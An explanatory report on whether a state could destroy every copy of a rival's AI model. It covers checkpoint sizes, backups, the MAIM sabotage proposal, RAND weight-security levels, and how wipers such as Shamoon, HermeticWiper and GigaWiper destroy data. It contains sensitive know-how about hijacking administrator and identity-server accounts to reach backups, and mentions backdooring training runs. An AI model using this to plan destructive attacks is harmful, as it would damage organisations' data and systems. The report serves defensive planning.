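# Could a state destroy every copy of a rival's AI model? Evidence from wiper attacks and backup recovery

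## Model weights, wipers and the proposal to deter AI projects by sabotage

A trained AI model is stored as a set of files containing its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. A leading developer needs months of work on many thousands of specialised chips to produce these weights, but copying them takes a storage system and a fast connection. Since 2025 a group of strategists has argued that states will sabotage rival AI projects they regard as a threat to their survival. One imagined method is to delete or damage the trained model. To succeed by deletion, a state would have to destroy every usable copy, and its target would be a company or government laboratory with money, good engineers and some reason to expect the attack.

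Nobody has publicly documented such an attempt against a leading model, so the closest evidence comes from wipers, which are malicious software built to destroy data. Ransomware, by contrast, scrambles data so that criminals can sell the key back to the owner, and spies usually copy data and leave the original alone. Shamoon hit the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012, NotPetya hit the shipping company Maersk in 2017, and other attacks have followed. Governments were behind many of them, the victims were often large and rich, and enough is now public to see who recovered and why.

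### What the files contain

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, as reprinted by Counsel Stack, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone who has all the weights, the software that reads them and enough chips can run the model without the training data or the data centre where it was trained.

Continuing to train a model takes more than its weights. At each training step, the software calculates a gradient, which is how much and in which direction a small change to each weight would alter the model's error. The optimizer is the part of the software that then changes the weights. Common optimizers such as Adam keep two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and use both to set the size of the next change. These averages are the optimizer state.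 *DataStates-LLM* (2026), a study of how training systems save their work, reports that the optimizer state makes up most of what a developer has to store and that a run cannot properly restart without it.

A checkpoint is a saved state of a training run, holding the weights and the optimizer state, from which training can resume. Developers save checkpoints throughout a run because chips and network links fail constantly in large clusters. After a failure, the system loads the latest checkpoint and loses only the work done since that save. Saving more often reduces this loss but takes time. According to *LLMTailor* (2026), checkpointing can take up 12% of total training time in large runs, and as much as 43%. Developers therefore practise recovering from lost machines long before any attack.

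Checkpoints are small by the standards of a data centre. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes the training software of the Allen Institute for AI, which stores each weight as a 32-bit number together with two optimizer values, a total of 12 bytes per weight. A checkpoint of a model with 166.7 billion weights therefore takes up 1,863 GiB, or about two terabytes. By the same arithmetic, the 1.2-trillion-weight model in the paper's throughput tests would need about 14.4 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Its weights alone, at 32 bits, would need about 4.8 terabytes. The leading companies do not publish the sizes of their models, but even a model ten times larger than this one would fit in a small rack of disks.

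Tao and colleagues also save each piece of a checkpoint by its place in the whole model rather than by the chip that held it, so that a run can resume on a different arrangement of machines. They did this for engineering convenience, but it would also let a developer who has lost a cluster use the checkpoint on other machines.

Losing the optimizer state is a much smaller loss than losing the weights. An owner who still had the weights could run the model and train it further with fresh running averages, though training would be somewhat unstable at first. People who adapt openly released models routinely train this way, since such releases normally contain only weights. An owner left with only the running averages would have nothing usable.

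### Copies that follow and copies that stay put

The number of copies of a model is a poor guide to whether one will survive, because some copies change when the original does. A replica is a live copy that the storage system automatically updates to match the original. Developers keep replicas so that a failed disk or a severed cable does not interrupt work, and replicas serve that purpose well. But if an intruder with an administrator's password deletes a checkpoint, the storage system deletes the replica too, and within a few minutes both are gone.

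An offline backup is a copy that no network connection or remote login can reach, such as a tape in a vault, so the noon deletion does not affect it. But it holds only what existed when someone last connected it, so someone has to keep reconnecting it to bring it up to date. An immutable backup stays on the network, where the intruder may be able to see it, but the storage system will not change or delete it before a set date, even if an administrator orders it to. That protection depends on the system that enforces the date, and it does not help if the building burns down.

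Two further terms describe how a whole set of copies can fail. The retention window is how far back in time the backups reach. If an intruder alters a model on 1 March, the owner notices on 15 April and the backups reach back thirty days, then every backup carries the alteration, however well the owner guarded them. A shared failure is a single event, or the loss of a single password, key or site, that destroys several copies at once. Five copies protected by the same password are no safer than one copy against an intruder who has that password. If the owner encrypted all five and kept the only key on a server that the attack destroyed, none of them can be used.

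### The MAIM proposal

The idea that states will attack each other's AI projects comes, in its present form, from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human beings at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state with sole control of such a system might overpower every rival, and that a state that lost control of one would endanger its rivals as well as itself. Other states would therefore have strong reason to stop the project before it finished, they argue, and would threaten to do so. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of Mutual Assured Destruction.

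Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) resembles nuclear deterrence less closely than its name suggests. Nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation after an attack, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, describe MAIM as preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. A state would act when it saw a rival's project as an imminent threat. Their main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers. They also argue that the threat of sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove afterwards who carried out the sabotage.

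The 2025 paper lists several ways to sabotage an AI project. Insiders could alter the weights. Attackers could corrupt weights and gradients during training, so that the run goes wrong without an obvious cause, or target a data centre's cooling and power supply. The paper arranges such measures on an escalation ladder that runs from covert sabotage through overt cyberattacks and physical strikes to hostilities beyond AI. It classes "deleting code" as overt sabotage. Escalating in steps gives the target a chance to back down and lets an attacker find out whether milder measures work before trying harsher ones.

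Deletion belongs on an overt rung because the owner would notice the missing files and quickly start an investigation. The ladder's wording is loose, though. Code usually means the software that trains and runs a model, while weights are data, and a company might lose one and keep the other.

Neither the paper's chapter on deterrence nor Hendrycks and Khoja's reply discusses backups. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are vulnerable because data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, most laboratories have lax security, and the supply chain for chips is fragile. These points suggest that a state could get into a project or cut off its hardware supply, but they do not show that no copy of the model would survive. Hendrycks and Khoja also advise against hardening a project in ways that a rival might see as a drastic escalation, but keeping a backup tape in a vault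 is a modest measure that any competent computing department would consider anyway.

Critics such as Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, have mostly debated whether the nuclear comparison holds. *Refining MAIM*, an essay David Abecassis wrote for a Machine Intelligence Research Institute series, comes closest to the question of copies, though it represents only his own views. He observes that developers who discover interference with a training run can return to the last good state before it, so they lose time but not the project, but he offers no cases in support. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the same institute, lists among its open questions which methods of sabotage states might use and how well each would work.

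### Deleting, corrupting and denying

Arguments about sabotage often run together three aims that call for different attacks and that fail for different reasons.

An attacker who wants to delete the model has to find every copy from which the owner could recover. If even one copy survives, the owner loses only the training done after making it. The owner learns of the attack at once and can start restoring the model.

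Silent corruption is a deliberate change to a model's weights or training that leaves the model usable and that its owner doesn't notice. It might make the model a little worse at everything, or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on a particular trigger. Replicas and frequent backups help the attacker because they spread the altered version. To recover, the developer needs a checkpoint that it has good reason to believe nobody altered, and that can be hard to establish. Chips can also produce wrong results without any alarm, a fault engineers call silent data corruption, so an odd result in a training run is weak evidence of an attack. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that China might backdoor American training runs or might only claim to have done so. The claim alone could keep the United States from trusting its own models for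 military work.

An attacker who wants to **deny** a rival the means to train or run the model can leave the files alone, because weights are useless without chips, power, cooling and skilled staff. Most of the attacks Delaney lists are of this kind. In rising order of severity, they are cyberattacks on training runs and data centres, covert physical sabotage such as cutting fibre-optic cables, the assassination of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes, tactical nuclear strikes, and nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere that would wreck electronics across the continental United States. Only the cyberattacks might target the model itself. The others would leave a backup in a distant vault intact but deprive its owner of the means to use it.

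Delaney counts such actions as a success only if they delay American AI development by at least six months. That threshold is also sensible for deletion, and demanding, because the delay depends on the age of the best surviving copy and the time needed to get a cluster running again. If no copy survives, the delay depends on how long the developer would need to train a replacement.

Lawmakers have so far worried more about theft and tampering than about loss. The California law counts unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, their modification or their exfiltration (copying them out) as a critical safety incident if death or bodily injury results. Deletion is not on the list, so wiping a model would not, on that ground alone, count as such an incident. That makes sense in a law about harm to the public, since losing a model mainly harms the company that owns it.

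### Where the comparison with past wiper attacks is weak

Past victims of wipers mostly lost office desktops and the servers that ran their networks, so their recovery times largely reflect how long it takes to rebuild and reconnect thousands of ordinary machines. An AI company could load a model checkpoint quickly if it had a working cluster available. If the attack had also damaged the cluster or its control software, the company would have to rebuild systems on specialised equipment, and the wiper cases offer little evidence about that. These cases help show how destruction spreads and which copies it reaches, but they are a shaky basis for predicting how many days an AI company would be down.

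Weights are also a few files, and easy to copy. A shipping company's working data sits on thousands of machines and changes by the hour, so its backups are always somewhat out of date. A finished model's weights do not change, so a copy made the day training ended is just as good two years later. This strongly favours the defender for finished models, but much less so for a training run in progress, where the latest version is the valuable one. However, files that are easy to copy are easy to steal, and every extra copy is another thing to guard, so a developer who fears spies has a reason to keep fewer copies than one who fears only wipers.

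## How many copies of a model exist and where they are kept

During training, a model may exist only as a few recent checkpoints, all in one data centre. Once a company sells access to the model, thousands of machines may hold it, and if the company publishes the weights, nobody can count the copies. How hard it would be for a state to delete a rival's model therefore depends greatly on when it strikes.

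### How large the files are

The cost of making another copy depends on its size. A full checkpoint, as described earlier, takes 12 bytes per weight. Developers commonly store finished weights at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, and can compress them further with some loss of quality. For a model with one trillion weights, the sizes are as follows.

| What the owner stores | Bytes per weight | Size for one trillion weights |
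|---|---|---|
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.5 | 0.5 TB |
| Weights at 16 bits | 2 | 2 TB |
| Weights at 32 bits | 4 | 4 TB |
| Full checkpoint (32-bit weights and optimizer state) | 12 | 12 TB |

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, reported similar sizes in a study of how to protect weights from theft, with some leading models already taking up a terabyte or more.

RAND also advises developers to assume that a thief would take a 4-bit version, because models stored that way still perform decently. An owner who fears deletion could keep a 4-bit copy too. At half a terabyte, it would fit on a pocket-sized drive and preserve most of what the model can do, though it would be a poorer starting point for further training than the original. RAND adds that even a quarter of some models' weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities. An attacker who wants to destroy the model,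 however, gains little while a single complete copy remains.

### A training run in progress

During training, the newest version of the model exists only in the memory of the cluster's chips, and it vanishes if the power fails. The lasting copies are the checkpoints, and how often a developer saves one depends on how long a save takes and how often the cluster breaks down. A textbook approximation gives the best interval as

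$$\text{interval} \approx \sqrt{2 \times \text{time per save} \times \text{average time between failures}}$$

If each save halts the run for one minute and something fails every three hours, the best interval between saves is the square root of 2 × 1 × 180, or about 19 minutes. Leading companies rarely publish their checkpoint schedules, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a large run produces checkpoints many times a day.

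No developer would want to keep every checkpoint, because at 12 terabytes each, saving one every 19 minutes produces about 900 terabytes a day and more than 80 petabytes over three months. Training software therefore commonly has a setting that keeps the last few checkpoints and automatically deletes older ones, and teams occasionally keep one permanently. Keeping one a day for three months would take about 1.1 petabytes, and one a week about 160 terabytes. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on the run could afford to store either amount.

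Each saved checkpoint holds the model as it was at a different point in training, so the checkpoints are not copies of one another. The software that manages a training run has permission to delete checkpoints automatically, so an intruder who controls that software may not need any further permission to remove them.

At this stage, where the copies are kept matters more than how many there are. Training systems usually write checkpoints first to storage in the same data centre, because that is fastest and a restarted run will need them there. Twenty recent checkpoints may then depend on one building, one storage system and one small group of administrators, so a single failure could destroy them all. Sending a checkpoint elsewhere is not technically hard, since 12 terabytes takes about 16 minutes over a link that carries 100 gigabits a second. Sending one to a separate site each day limits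 the potential loss to about a day of training, whereas a company that waits until the end risks losing the whole run.

### A finished model that nobody outside has seen

When training ends, the company can set the optimizer state aside and work with the weights alone, which shrinks each copy from 12 terabytes to 2. The number of copies then tends to grow because several teams need the model at once. Some test it for dangerous abilities, others train it further to follow instructions, and engineers prepare it for customers.

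RAND's study is a good guide to how many copies of a model might exist, because it describes where the weights would be kept at five levels of security. The levels run from SL1, which stops only trivial attackers, to SL5, which could plausibly stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND drew them up after interviewing 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies. They are benchmarks, and RAND does not claim that any company meets them.

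At SL2, a company may have several untracked copies on its internal network, because researchers copy the weights to other servers to work on them. At SL3, the weights are kept only in a small number of centrally managed places, perhaps one each for training, research and production. No more than 20 people can make copies, and each new full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. SL4 still allows several protected installations, each with its own copy, and an installation might be a single server or a whole data centre.

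A careful company might hold three or four complete copies of an unreleased model, while a less careful one might hold dozens without knowing how many. The less careful company's model is easier to steal but harder to destroy, because an attacker working from the company's records would miss any unrecorded copy. However, the company might also have forgotten that copy, or not know whether it was the final version.

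An unreleased model also has related versions, such as test versions and the base model from before it was trained to follow instructions. If an attack destroyed the final version but left the base model, the company would have to repeat only the later stages of training. An attacker who wanted to set the project back a long way would have to find the related versions too.

### A model in service

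A company with many customers has to run many copies of a model at once, because one set of chips can handle only a limited number of requests at a time. If each copy needs 16 chips and the company assigns 100,000 chips to the model, it runs 6,250 copies.

Most of these copies would be little help after an attack because they sit in the chips' memory and disappear when a machine restarts. The machine then reloads the weights from a file on its own disk or in nearby storage. There may be only a few lasting copies in each region where the company operates. The company also manages them together, through a release system that can replace an old model with a new one everywhere. An intruder who took over that system might be able to remove the model everywhere too.

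Selling a model through other companies' clouds makes its copies less dependent on any one company's security. Anthropic, for example, sells its Claude models directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Amazon and Google have separate administrators and accounts, so one stolen password should not give access to both. But the copies' independence also depends on who holds the encryption keys and who can order a deletion, which companies do not usually disclose.

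Some copies sit at government sites, where the developer has even less control. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to deploy o1, or another of its o-series reasoning models, on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Researchers from the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories would share the machine. Los Alamos described the plan as installing the models on its own supercomputer, which it would then move to a secure, classified network. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it had moved Venado and that the machine was running o3.

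A model that runs on the laboratory's own chips inside a classified network must have its weights inside that network too. The announcements therefore imply that the US government held at least one complete copy of o3, behind security that OpenAI did not run. That copy could survive even if every server at OpenAI and Microsoft were lost. It would still be an awkward backup, because OpenAI would need the government's agreement to get it back, and newer models have long since surpassed o3.

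### Published weights

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. A downloaded model runs without contacting the developer, on machines the developer can't access. The developer can take down the download page and withdraw the licence, but people who have already downloaded the file still have it and can pass it on. RAND therefore sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once it is public.

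A model can also be made public against its owner's will. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024.

Publishing a model protects it almost completely against deletion. If an attacker erased every copy the developer held, the developer could download the model from a stranger and check the file against a digital fingerprint recorded at release, a short number computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the contents. To destroy the model, an attacker would have to erase every copy kept by any person or company in any country, without knowing who had one.

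However, the models a state would most want to delete are mostly private. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models whose developers keep the weights private are on average more capable than those with published weights. A rival's most advanced model will usually be private, and often still in training, with far fewer copies than a published model.

### Secrecy calls for few copies and survival for many

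RAND treats gathering all copies of the weights onto a limited number of controlled and monitored systems as a precondition for many other protections. It notes that an extra, less secure copy can undo otherwise comprehensive security. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal by Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, also lists such copies among the ways to bypass a company's main defences. Removing copies for this reason also leaves fewer for a wiper to find.

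RAND limited its study to theft, copying and mimicry of weights, but it acknowledged that protecting a model's integrity and availability also matters. The study was not meant to be a complete security plan.

Several of the stricter measures would make ordinary backups difficult. At security level 4 (SL4), RAND recommends hardware that limits how much data can leave a protected installation over the network, and suggests capping it at about 5% of the size of the weights per year. At that rate, a full copy of a model would take about 20 years to reach another site. The cap would severely hinder a thief, but it would not stop a wiper, because the attacker only has to get a short command in.

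Under the stricter SL5, weights trained on an isolated network could leave it only inside a sealed hardware module that can run the model and train it further but cannot output the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, also proposes hardware modules to protect weights, chiefly against theft and misuse. A company left with only RAND's sealed modules could still use its model but couldn't load the weights onto an ordinary cluster. RAND leaves open whether one module should be able to copy its weights to another. This matters for the model's survival because if modules can't do this, the number of working ones will fall as they break.

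Encryption creates a similar problem. At SL5, RAND would forbid any other way to recover a lost key, so losing the only key would make every copy it protected unusable. The keys are tiny and the company can store them apart from the weights, but it has to protect them from loss as carefully as from theft.

Giving fewer people access, using software that runs only approved code, and requiring two people to approve sensitive actions would all hinder wipers as well as spies. The decoys that RAND recommends at SL3, such as a fake set of weights that triggers an alarm when opened, might also help against both. An attacker trying to delete every copy would probably touch the fake one too, although RAND notes that many experts consider decoys ineffective.

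An attacker who erased every copy of a model's weights would probably leave much of the knowledge needed to train a replacement. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up from RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) examine the techniques and design knowledge behind AI systems. They consider this knowledge harder to protect than weights, because it exists in code, documents, conversations and people's heads, whereas a company can gather its weights on secured servers. By the same reasoning, the knowledge is also harder to destroy.

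### Guidance that covers both

*Foundational Security Practices*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI companies founded, recommends robust backup and disaster recovery so that a company can quickly restore a model after corruption, tampering or loss. The guidance is general and leaves each company to decide how many copies to keep and how to keep them secret.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed attempt to combine the two aims in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard written for a non-profit task force that includes security staff from AI companies. They name availability as an objective alongside confidentiality and integrity, and recognise that hostile states may want to stop a rival from acquiring advanced AI as well as steal it themselves.

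Their design keeps the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines, each in a single facility. A company may set up several enclaves at different facilities but may not connect them directly by network. Anything too large for an enclave's limited outbound connection has to travel on encrypted physical media, such as a locked disk carried by a courier. Such a disk could carry a backup to a second enclave, where an intruder in the first would have no direct network route to it. This allows backups more freely than RAND's SL5, where only the sealed modules could leave the isolated network.

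The draft does not yet require such a backup. It adds to a US government catalogue of security controls and covers only measures that take years to prepare. It adds nothing to the catalogue's contingency planning controls, which include backups. Thiergart and colleagues also expect companies to follow most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, so the omission doesn't mean they consider backups unnecessary.

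The draft requires links between facilities to pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic, but it leaves open how far separate secure areas should avoid sharing power, cooling and fire suppression. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest that chips might erase sensitive data when they detect tampering. That would hinder someone who had stolen a chip, but an attacker who only wanted to destroy the model might trigger the erasure deliberately, so the feature is safe only if another copy exists elsewhere.

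The rule about physical media causes the most difficulty during a training run, when a model is also most exposed to deletion. A finished model has to leave the building only once, on a drive that one person can carry. A run produces a new 12-terabyte checkpoint many times a day, and after an attack on the site's storage, only checkpoints already moved off-site are sure to survive. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily transfers on physical media as a speculative way to train one model across several sites, and a company could send out checkpoints on the same schedule. If it sent them weekly instead, it could lose up to a week of training in an attack.

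## How wipers destroy data and what limits their reach

A wiper can ruin a file in several ways, and some leave more for an expert to recover than others. This matters most to a developer whose newest checkpoints were all on one storage system. Most published analyses describe wipers for Windows, which runs on office computers, while AI clusters generally run Linux, so most of the programs described here would not work on a cluster. However, files, disks and accounts behave in much the same way there.

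### Deleting and overwriting files

When an operating system deletes a file, it only marks the space as free. The contents stay on the disk until new data overwrites them. CrowdStrike's *The Anatomy of Wiper Malware, Part 1* (2022), a security company's review of a decade of wipers, describes three families that only deleted files in this way. An examiner can often recover such files by carving, which means searching the raw disk for recognisable contents without using the file system's index. Carving is unreliable when the pieces of a file are scattered across the disk. On a training cluster, recovery would also have to be quick, because each new checkpoint may overwrite the deleted files.

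Most wipers therefore overwrite a file with junk before deleting it, or instead of deleting it. On a modern drive, one pass permanently destroys the old contents, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a survey of the field. But solid-state drives can retain old data because they write new data to fresh memory cells and clear the old ones later. *From Cyber Threat to Data Shield* (2025), a paper on secure erasure, cites research that found between 4% and 75% of the old data still on such drives after overwriting. That range is too wide for an owner to plan around, and shuffled fragments of a weights file would be of little use anyway.

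A 20-terabyte hard disk that accepts 250 megabytes a second takes about 22 hours to fill, so wipers often overwrite only the first part of each file, which is enough to ruin most documents and databases. Model weights would probably survive this better. If a developer stores a 2-terabyte model as 400 files of 5 gigabytes, and a wiper ruins the first megabyte of each, it destroys 400 megabytes, or 0.02% of the model. The start of such a file often lists what follows, but the developer's software wrote that list and could recreate it. Engineers might then fill the gaps from an older checkpoint and train a little further. This repair is plausible but unproven, and an attacker who knew the target would overwrite everything.

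An attacker can overwrite a single model quickly, because a cluster's storage spreads each file over many disks that all write at once. At 20 gigabytes a second, overwriting a 2-terabyte model takes under two minutes. Overwriting an archive of daily checkpoints from a three-month run, about 1.1 petabytes, would take some 15 hours at the same rate, long enough for someone to notice.

### Destroying the records that lead to the data

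Every disk has a few small records that a computer needs before it can use anything else on the disk. One contains the startup instructions and the layout of the disk's sections. On Windows, another record, the master file table, lists every file and where its pieces are stored. A wiper can wreck these records in seconds, and the machine will not restart even though most of the data is still on the disk.

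If a wiper damages only the partition table, an expert can sometimes rebuild it and recover nearly everything. If the master file table is badly corrupted as well, only carving and partial reconstruction remain, as the forensic specialist Andrea Fortuna explains in *Why DFIR teams need to look beyond the MBR* (2026). HermeticWiper, which attackers launched at Ukraine in 2022, damages both tables. According to *HermeticWiper*, an analysis by the security company ThreatDown, the wiper's developers also wanted to break files into scattered pieces and overwrite them.

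A training cluster's storage has an equivalent of the master file table, an index of which disks hold which pieces of each file, usually kept on dedicated servers. If an attacker destroyed only that index, terabytes of weights would remain undamaged but split into pieces across hundreds of disks. Reassembling them might take weeks or be impossible.

Some wipers overwrite the whole disk. CrowdStrike notes that this is faster than searching for individual files, because the disk can write continuously, and that it leaves nothing for forensic methods to find. Microsoft's *GigaWiper* (2026) describes a tool that can do this on command. The same tool can also delete only the files Windows needs to start. This looks just as bad to the user, but a technician could move the disk to another computer and read the data.

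### Encryption, firmware and administrators' commands

GigaWiper can also encrypt files with a random key that it never saves. It leaves no ransom note, and even the attackers could not restore the files. If the encryption is sound, the owner can recover them only from a copy kept elsewhere. Attackers do make mistakes, though. ThreatDown reports that the ransomware used alongside HermeticWiper was so poorly made that victims' files could still be decrypted.

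Firmware is the software built into a device, such as a network card or a server's main board, that runs before any operating system loads. A device with ruined firmware may not start, and its owner has to reprogram its chips or replace it. Technicians can often recover the stored data by moving the disks to a working machine, unless the data is encrypted and the key was held in a chip in the dead one. For a model's owner, firmware damage is mainly a loss of hardware, which can be serious if the hardware is scarce AI chips. RAND's proposed sealed modules are an exception, because the weights cannot leave them and ruining a module also destroys the copy inside it.

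An attacker may not need destructive code. In March 2026 intruders erased laptops and phones belonging to staff of Stryker, an American medical technology company. A source told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that the intruders had apparently used the ordinary remote-wipe command in Microsoft Intune, a service for managing company devices. Security Affairs' *Attack on Stryker's Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* cites another unnamed source who said that nearly 80,000 devices were wiped in three hours. Stryker said that the attackers had deployed no malicious software.

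A customer whose cloud files are deleted cannot send the disks to a forensic laboratory, because the provider owns them and they also hold other customers' data. Recovery depends on the provider's settings, such as a grace period for restoring deleted files. An intruder who takes over an administrator's account can shorten that period if the account has permission to change it.

### What the account may change and what is connected

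Whatever the method, a wiper can destroy only what the account it runs under may change, and only what is connected when it runs.

An intruder using an ordinary employee's account can destroy that person's files and any shared folders the person can edit. HermeticWiper works only when run as an administrator. But intruders can sometimes gain more access by exploiting software flaws or by using one account to get into another. Security Affairs relays a report that the intruders at Stryker took over an administrator's account and used it to create a new one with the highest level of control.

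A wiper can erase a file server's data without ever running on the server. CrowdStrike found several wipers that start with drives other than the one running the operating system, including folders on other machines that the infected computer has open over the network. Keeping systems on separate networks can limit the damage. Shamoon disabled over 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco but did not affect oil production, which ran on separate networks, according to the company's account in CCDCOE's *Shamoon (2012)*, an entry in a reference work on cyber law.

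Attackers can't reach an offline backup because it isn't connected, and they can't change an immutable backup because the account they are using lacks permission. A backup disk that staff plug in for an hour each night would probably survive a wiper that struck at a random time, but not an intruder who had watched the routine and waited for the disk to be connected.

### Why accounts matter more than code

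Large organisations manage accounts through a central identity server, which checks passwords and determines what each account may do. Administrators can usually use it to send settings and software to every machine, so an attacker who controls the server can send a wiper the same way.

Attackers used Active Directory Group Policy to spread CaddyWiper in Ukraine in 2022, and later to spread another wiper, SwiftSlicer (Tenable's *Sandworm APT Deploys New SwiftSlicer Wiper Using Active Directory Group Policy*). CaddyWiper stops if it is running on the main identity server, as IBM's *CaddyWiper* explains. The attackers probably wanted to keep their access to the network while they disrupted everything else, according to Security Affairs' *CaddyWiper, a new data wiper hits Ukraine*.

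Wiper code is often unremarkable. CrowdStrike found that most wipers overwrite files with functions that Windows offers to any program, and Microsoft traced GigaWiper's three main destructive commands to three separate wipers, two of them known from earlier attacks. The Hacker News' *New GigaWiper Windows Backdoor Bundles Disk Wiping, Fake Ransomware, and Spyware* (2026) reports that attackers use GigaWiper once they are already inside a network. A simple wiper that an identity server sends to every machine will destroy far more than a sophisticated one on a single laptop.

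After the Stryker attack, the American cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), urged organisations to give each administrator only the powers the job requires and to have a second administrator approve actions such as wiping devices. Under the approval rule, one stolen account is not enough to wipe devices. The rule also has to cover the creation of administrators, or an intruder could appoint the second approver. Boris Balacheff, a technologist at HP, also recommends in *Reducing the blast radius of a destructive cyberattack* (2026) that backups not share login details with the systems they protect.

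### Speed against reach

A self-spreading wiper copies itself from machine to machine without waiting for instructions. It can cross a company in minutes, before anyone can respond, but it destroys only what its developers planned for, which often leaves out backups. In CrowdStrike's *The Anatomy of Wiper Malware, Part 4*, only one of the wiper families reviewed deleted the snapshots that Windows keeps on the same disk, although SwiftSlicer later destroyed them too. Threatpost's *Secrets of the Wiper*, however, reports that most wipers go after backups as well as files and startup records. The Threatpost article may be counting other kinds of backup, but even a wiper with a thorough list of standard backup products to target could miss a system that an AI company built for itself.

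Intruders who guide an attack by hand can study their target first. GigaWiper lets its operators take screenshots, record the screen, control a computer remotely, and send commands to every infected machine or only to chosen ones. They could spend weeks learning where the backups are and who can delete them. But each login and each new machine they enter gives the defenders another chance to catch them. Balacheff makes this point about attackers who target backups and administrators' consoles before they destroy anything.

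In *The Subversive Trilemma* (*International Security*, 2021), Maschmeyer argues that covert operations of this kind trade off speed, intensity and control, where speed means the time from starting an operation to its effect. An attacker who gains in one tends to lose in the others. His best examples are two attacks by Sandworm, a group of Russian military hackers. They prepared NotPetya in about six months, and it disabled an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine and spread to organisations in 65 countries, including Russia's state oil company. They spent twelve months on its successor, BadRabbit, which used reversible encryption, spread only when someone clicked on a fake software update, and reached about 200 targets.

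The pair fits the theory less neatly than it first appears, because 65% of BadRabbit's victims were in Russia, which is evidence against tight control. Maschmeyer's cases also come from a single conflict. In a 2022 critique for Lawfare, Jason Healey argues that Maschmeyer ignores several factors in concluding that such operations have limited use. An article in War on the Rocks accepts that American military hackers favour control and intensity over speed, and that their operations take weeks or months, but attributes this to the organisation's design rather than the technology.

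Even so, the trade-off is a serious constraint on a plan to delete every copy of a model. The attacker would need intensity to destroy all the copies, and control to find the unusual ones and stay hidden until the last moment, so it would have to give up speed. Sandworm worked for 31 months on its 2016 attack on Kyiv's power grid, and engineers restored the supply in 75 minutes. If a training run lasts a few months, a state that starts looking for a way in when it learns of the run may well be too late, so it would need to be inside the company already.

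### Which copies of a model one account can reach

The table shows which copies an intruder could destroy after taking over the account of a training cluster's storage administrator. It assumes a typical arrangement, though companies differ.

| Copy | Can the storage account destroy it? | What else the attacker would need |
|---|---|---|
| Recent checkpoints on the cluster's storage | Yes | Nothing |
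| Replicas and ordinary snapshots on the same system | Usually | Nothing |
| A copy at another of the company's sites | If the same account works there | Otherwise, control of the identity server |
| Weights in the memory of machines serving customers | No | Control of the system that manages those machines |
| A researcher's unrecorded copy on another server | No | Control of the identity server, and a way to find the copy |
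| An immutable backup | Not before its date | The provider's own powers, a flaw in the system, or access to the disks |
| A tape in a vault | No | Someone in the vault |
| A copy on a government's classified network | No | A separate intrusion |

It is hardest to tell whether an attacker can reach copies in other companies' clouds. Each provider has its own administrators, but the developer also has an account with each one, and many companies let staff log in to outside services through the company's own identity server. An intruder who controls that server may be able to log in to two or three clouds as the developer and delete the files in each. A developer can prevent this by keeping at least one copy under an account that its identity server cannot open, with a separate login that different people hold.

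## Shamoon and Saudi Aramco, 2012

In August 2012 a wiper erased most of the office computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, within hours. Aramco, which was supplying about a tenth of the world's oil, kept pumping. The attack is the best-known case of a rich organisation losing most of its machines at once. The company and people involved in the recovery gave quite different accounts of how well it coped.

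### The attack

The wiper, which researchers named Shamoon after a word in its code, began wiping data at 11:08 on the morning of Wednesday 15 August. More than 55,000 employees had stayed at home to prepare for Lailat al Qadr, one of the holiest nights in Islam, according to *Details of cyber attack against Saudi energy giant* (Perlroth, 2012), an excerpt from her reporting for the New York Times. In CNNMoney's *The inside story of the biggest hack in history* (2015), Chris Kubecka, a security consultant whom Aramco hired after the attack, described how the few people at work saw screens flicker and files disappear. Technicians pulled cables out of servers in data centres around the world and cut every office off from the internet. This stopped Shamoon from spreading, but it also caused some of the outage that followed.

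Accounts differ on how the attackers got in. Perlroth reported that a person with privileged access had released the virus, and that experts who studied the code suspected one or more insiders. In December 2012 Aramco and the Saudi interior ministry rejected this. AFP's *Oil giant says August cyber attack targeted all Saudi* (2012) quotes the ministry's spokesman as saying that no employees or contractors were involved. Arab News reported from the same briefing that the attackers had tried for a month before succeeding with spear phishing (deceptive emails written for particular recipients). Kubecka also blamed an email, which she said a company computer technician had opened.

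These versions are hard to tell apart, since an intruder using a technician's stolen account would leave much the same traces as a disloyal technician. Aramco had an obvious reason to prefer the version without a disloyal insider, and it did not publish its evidence.

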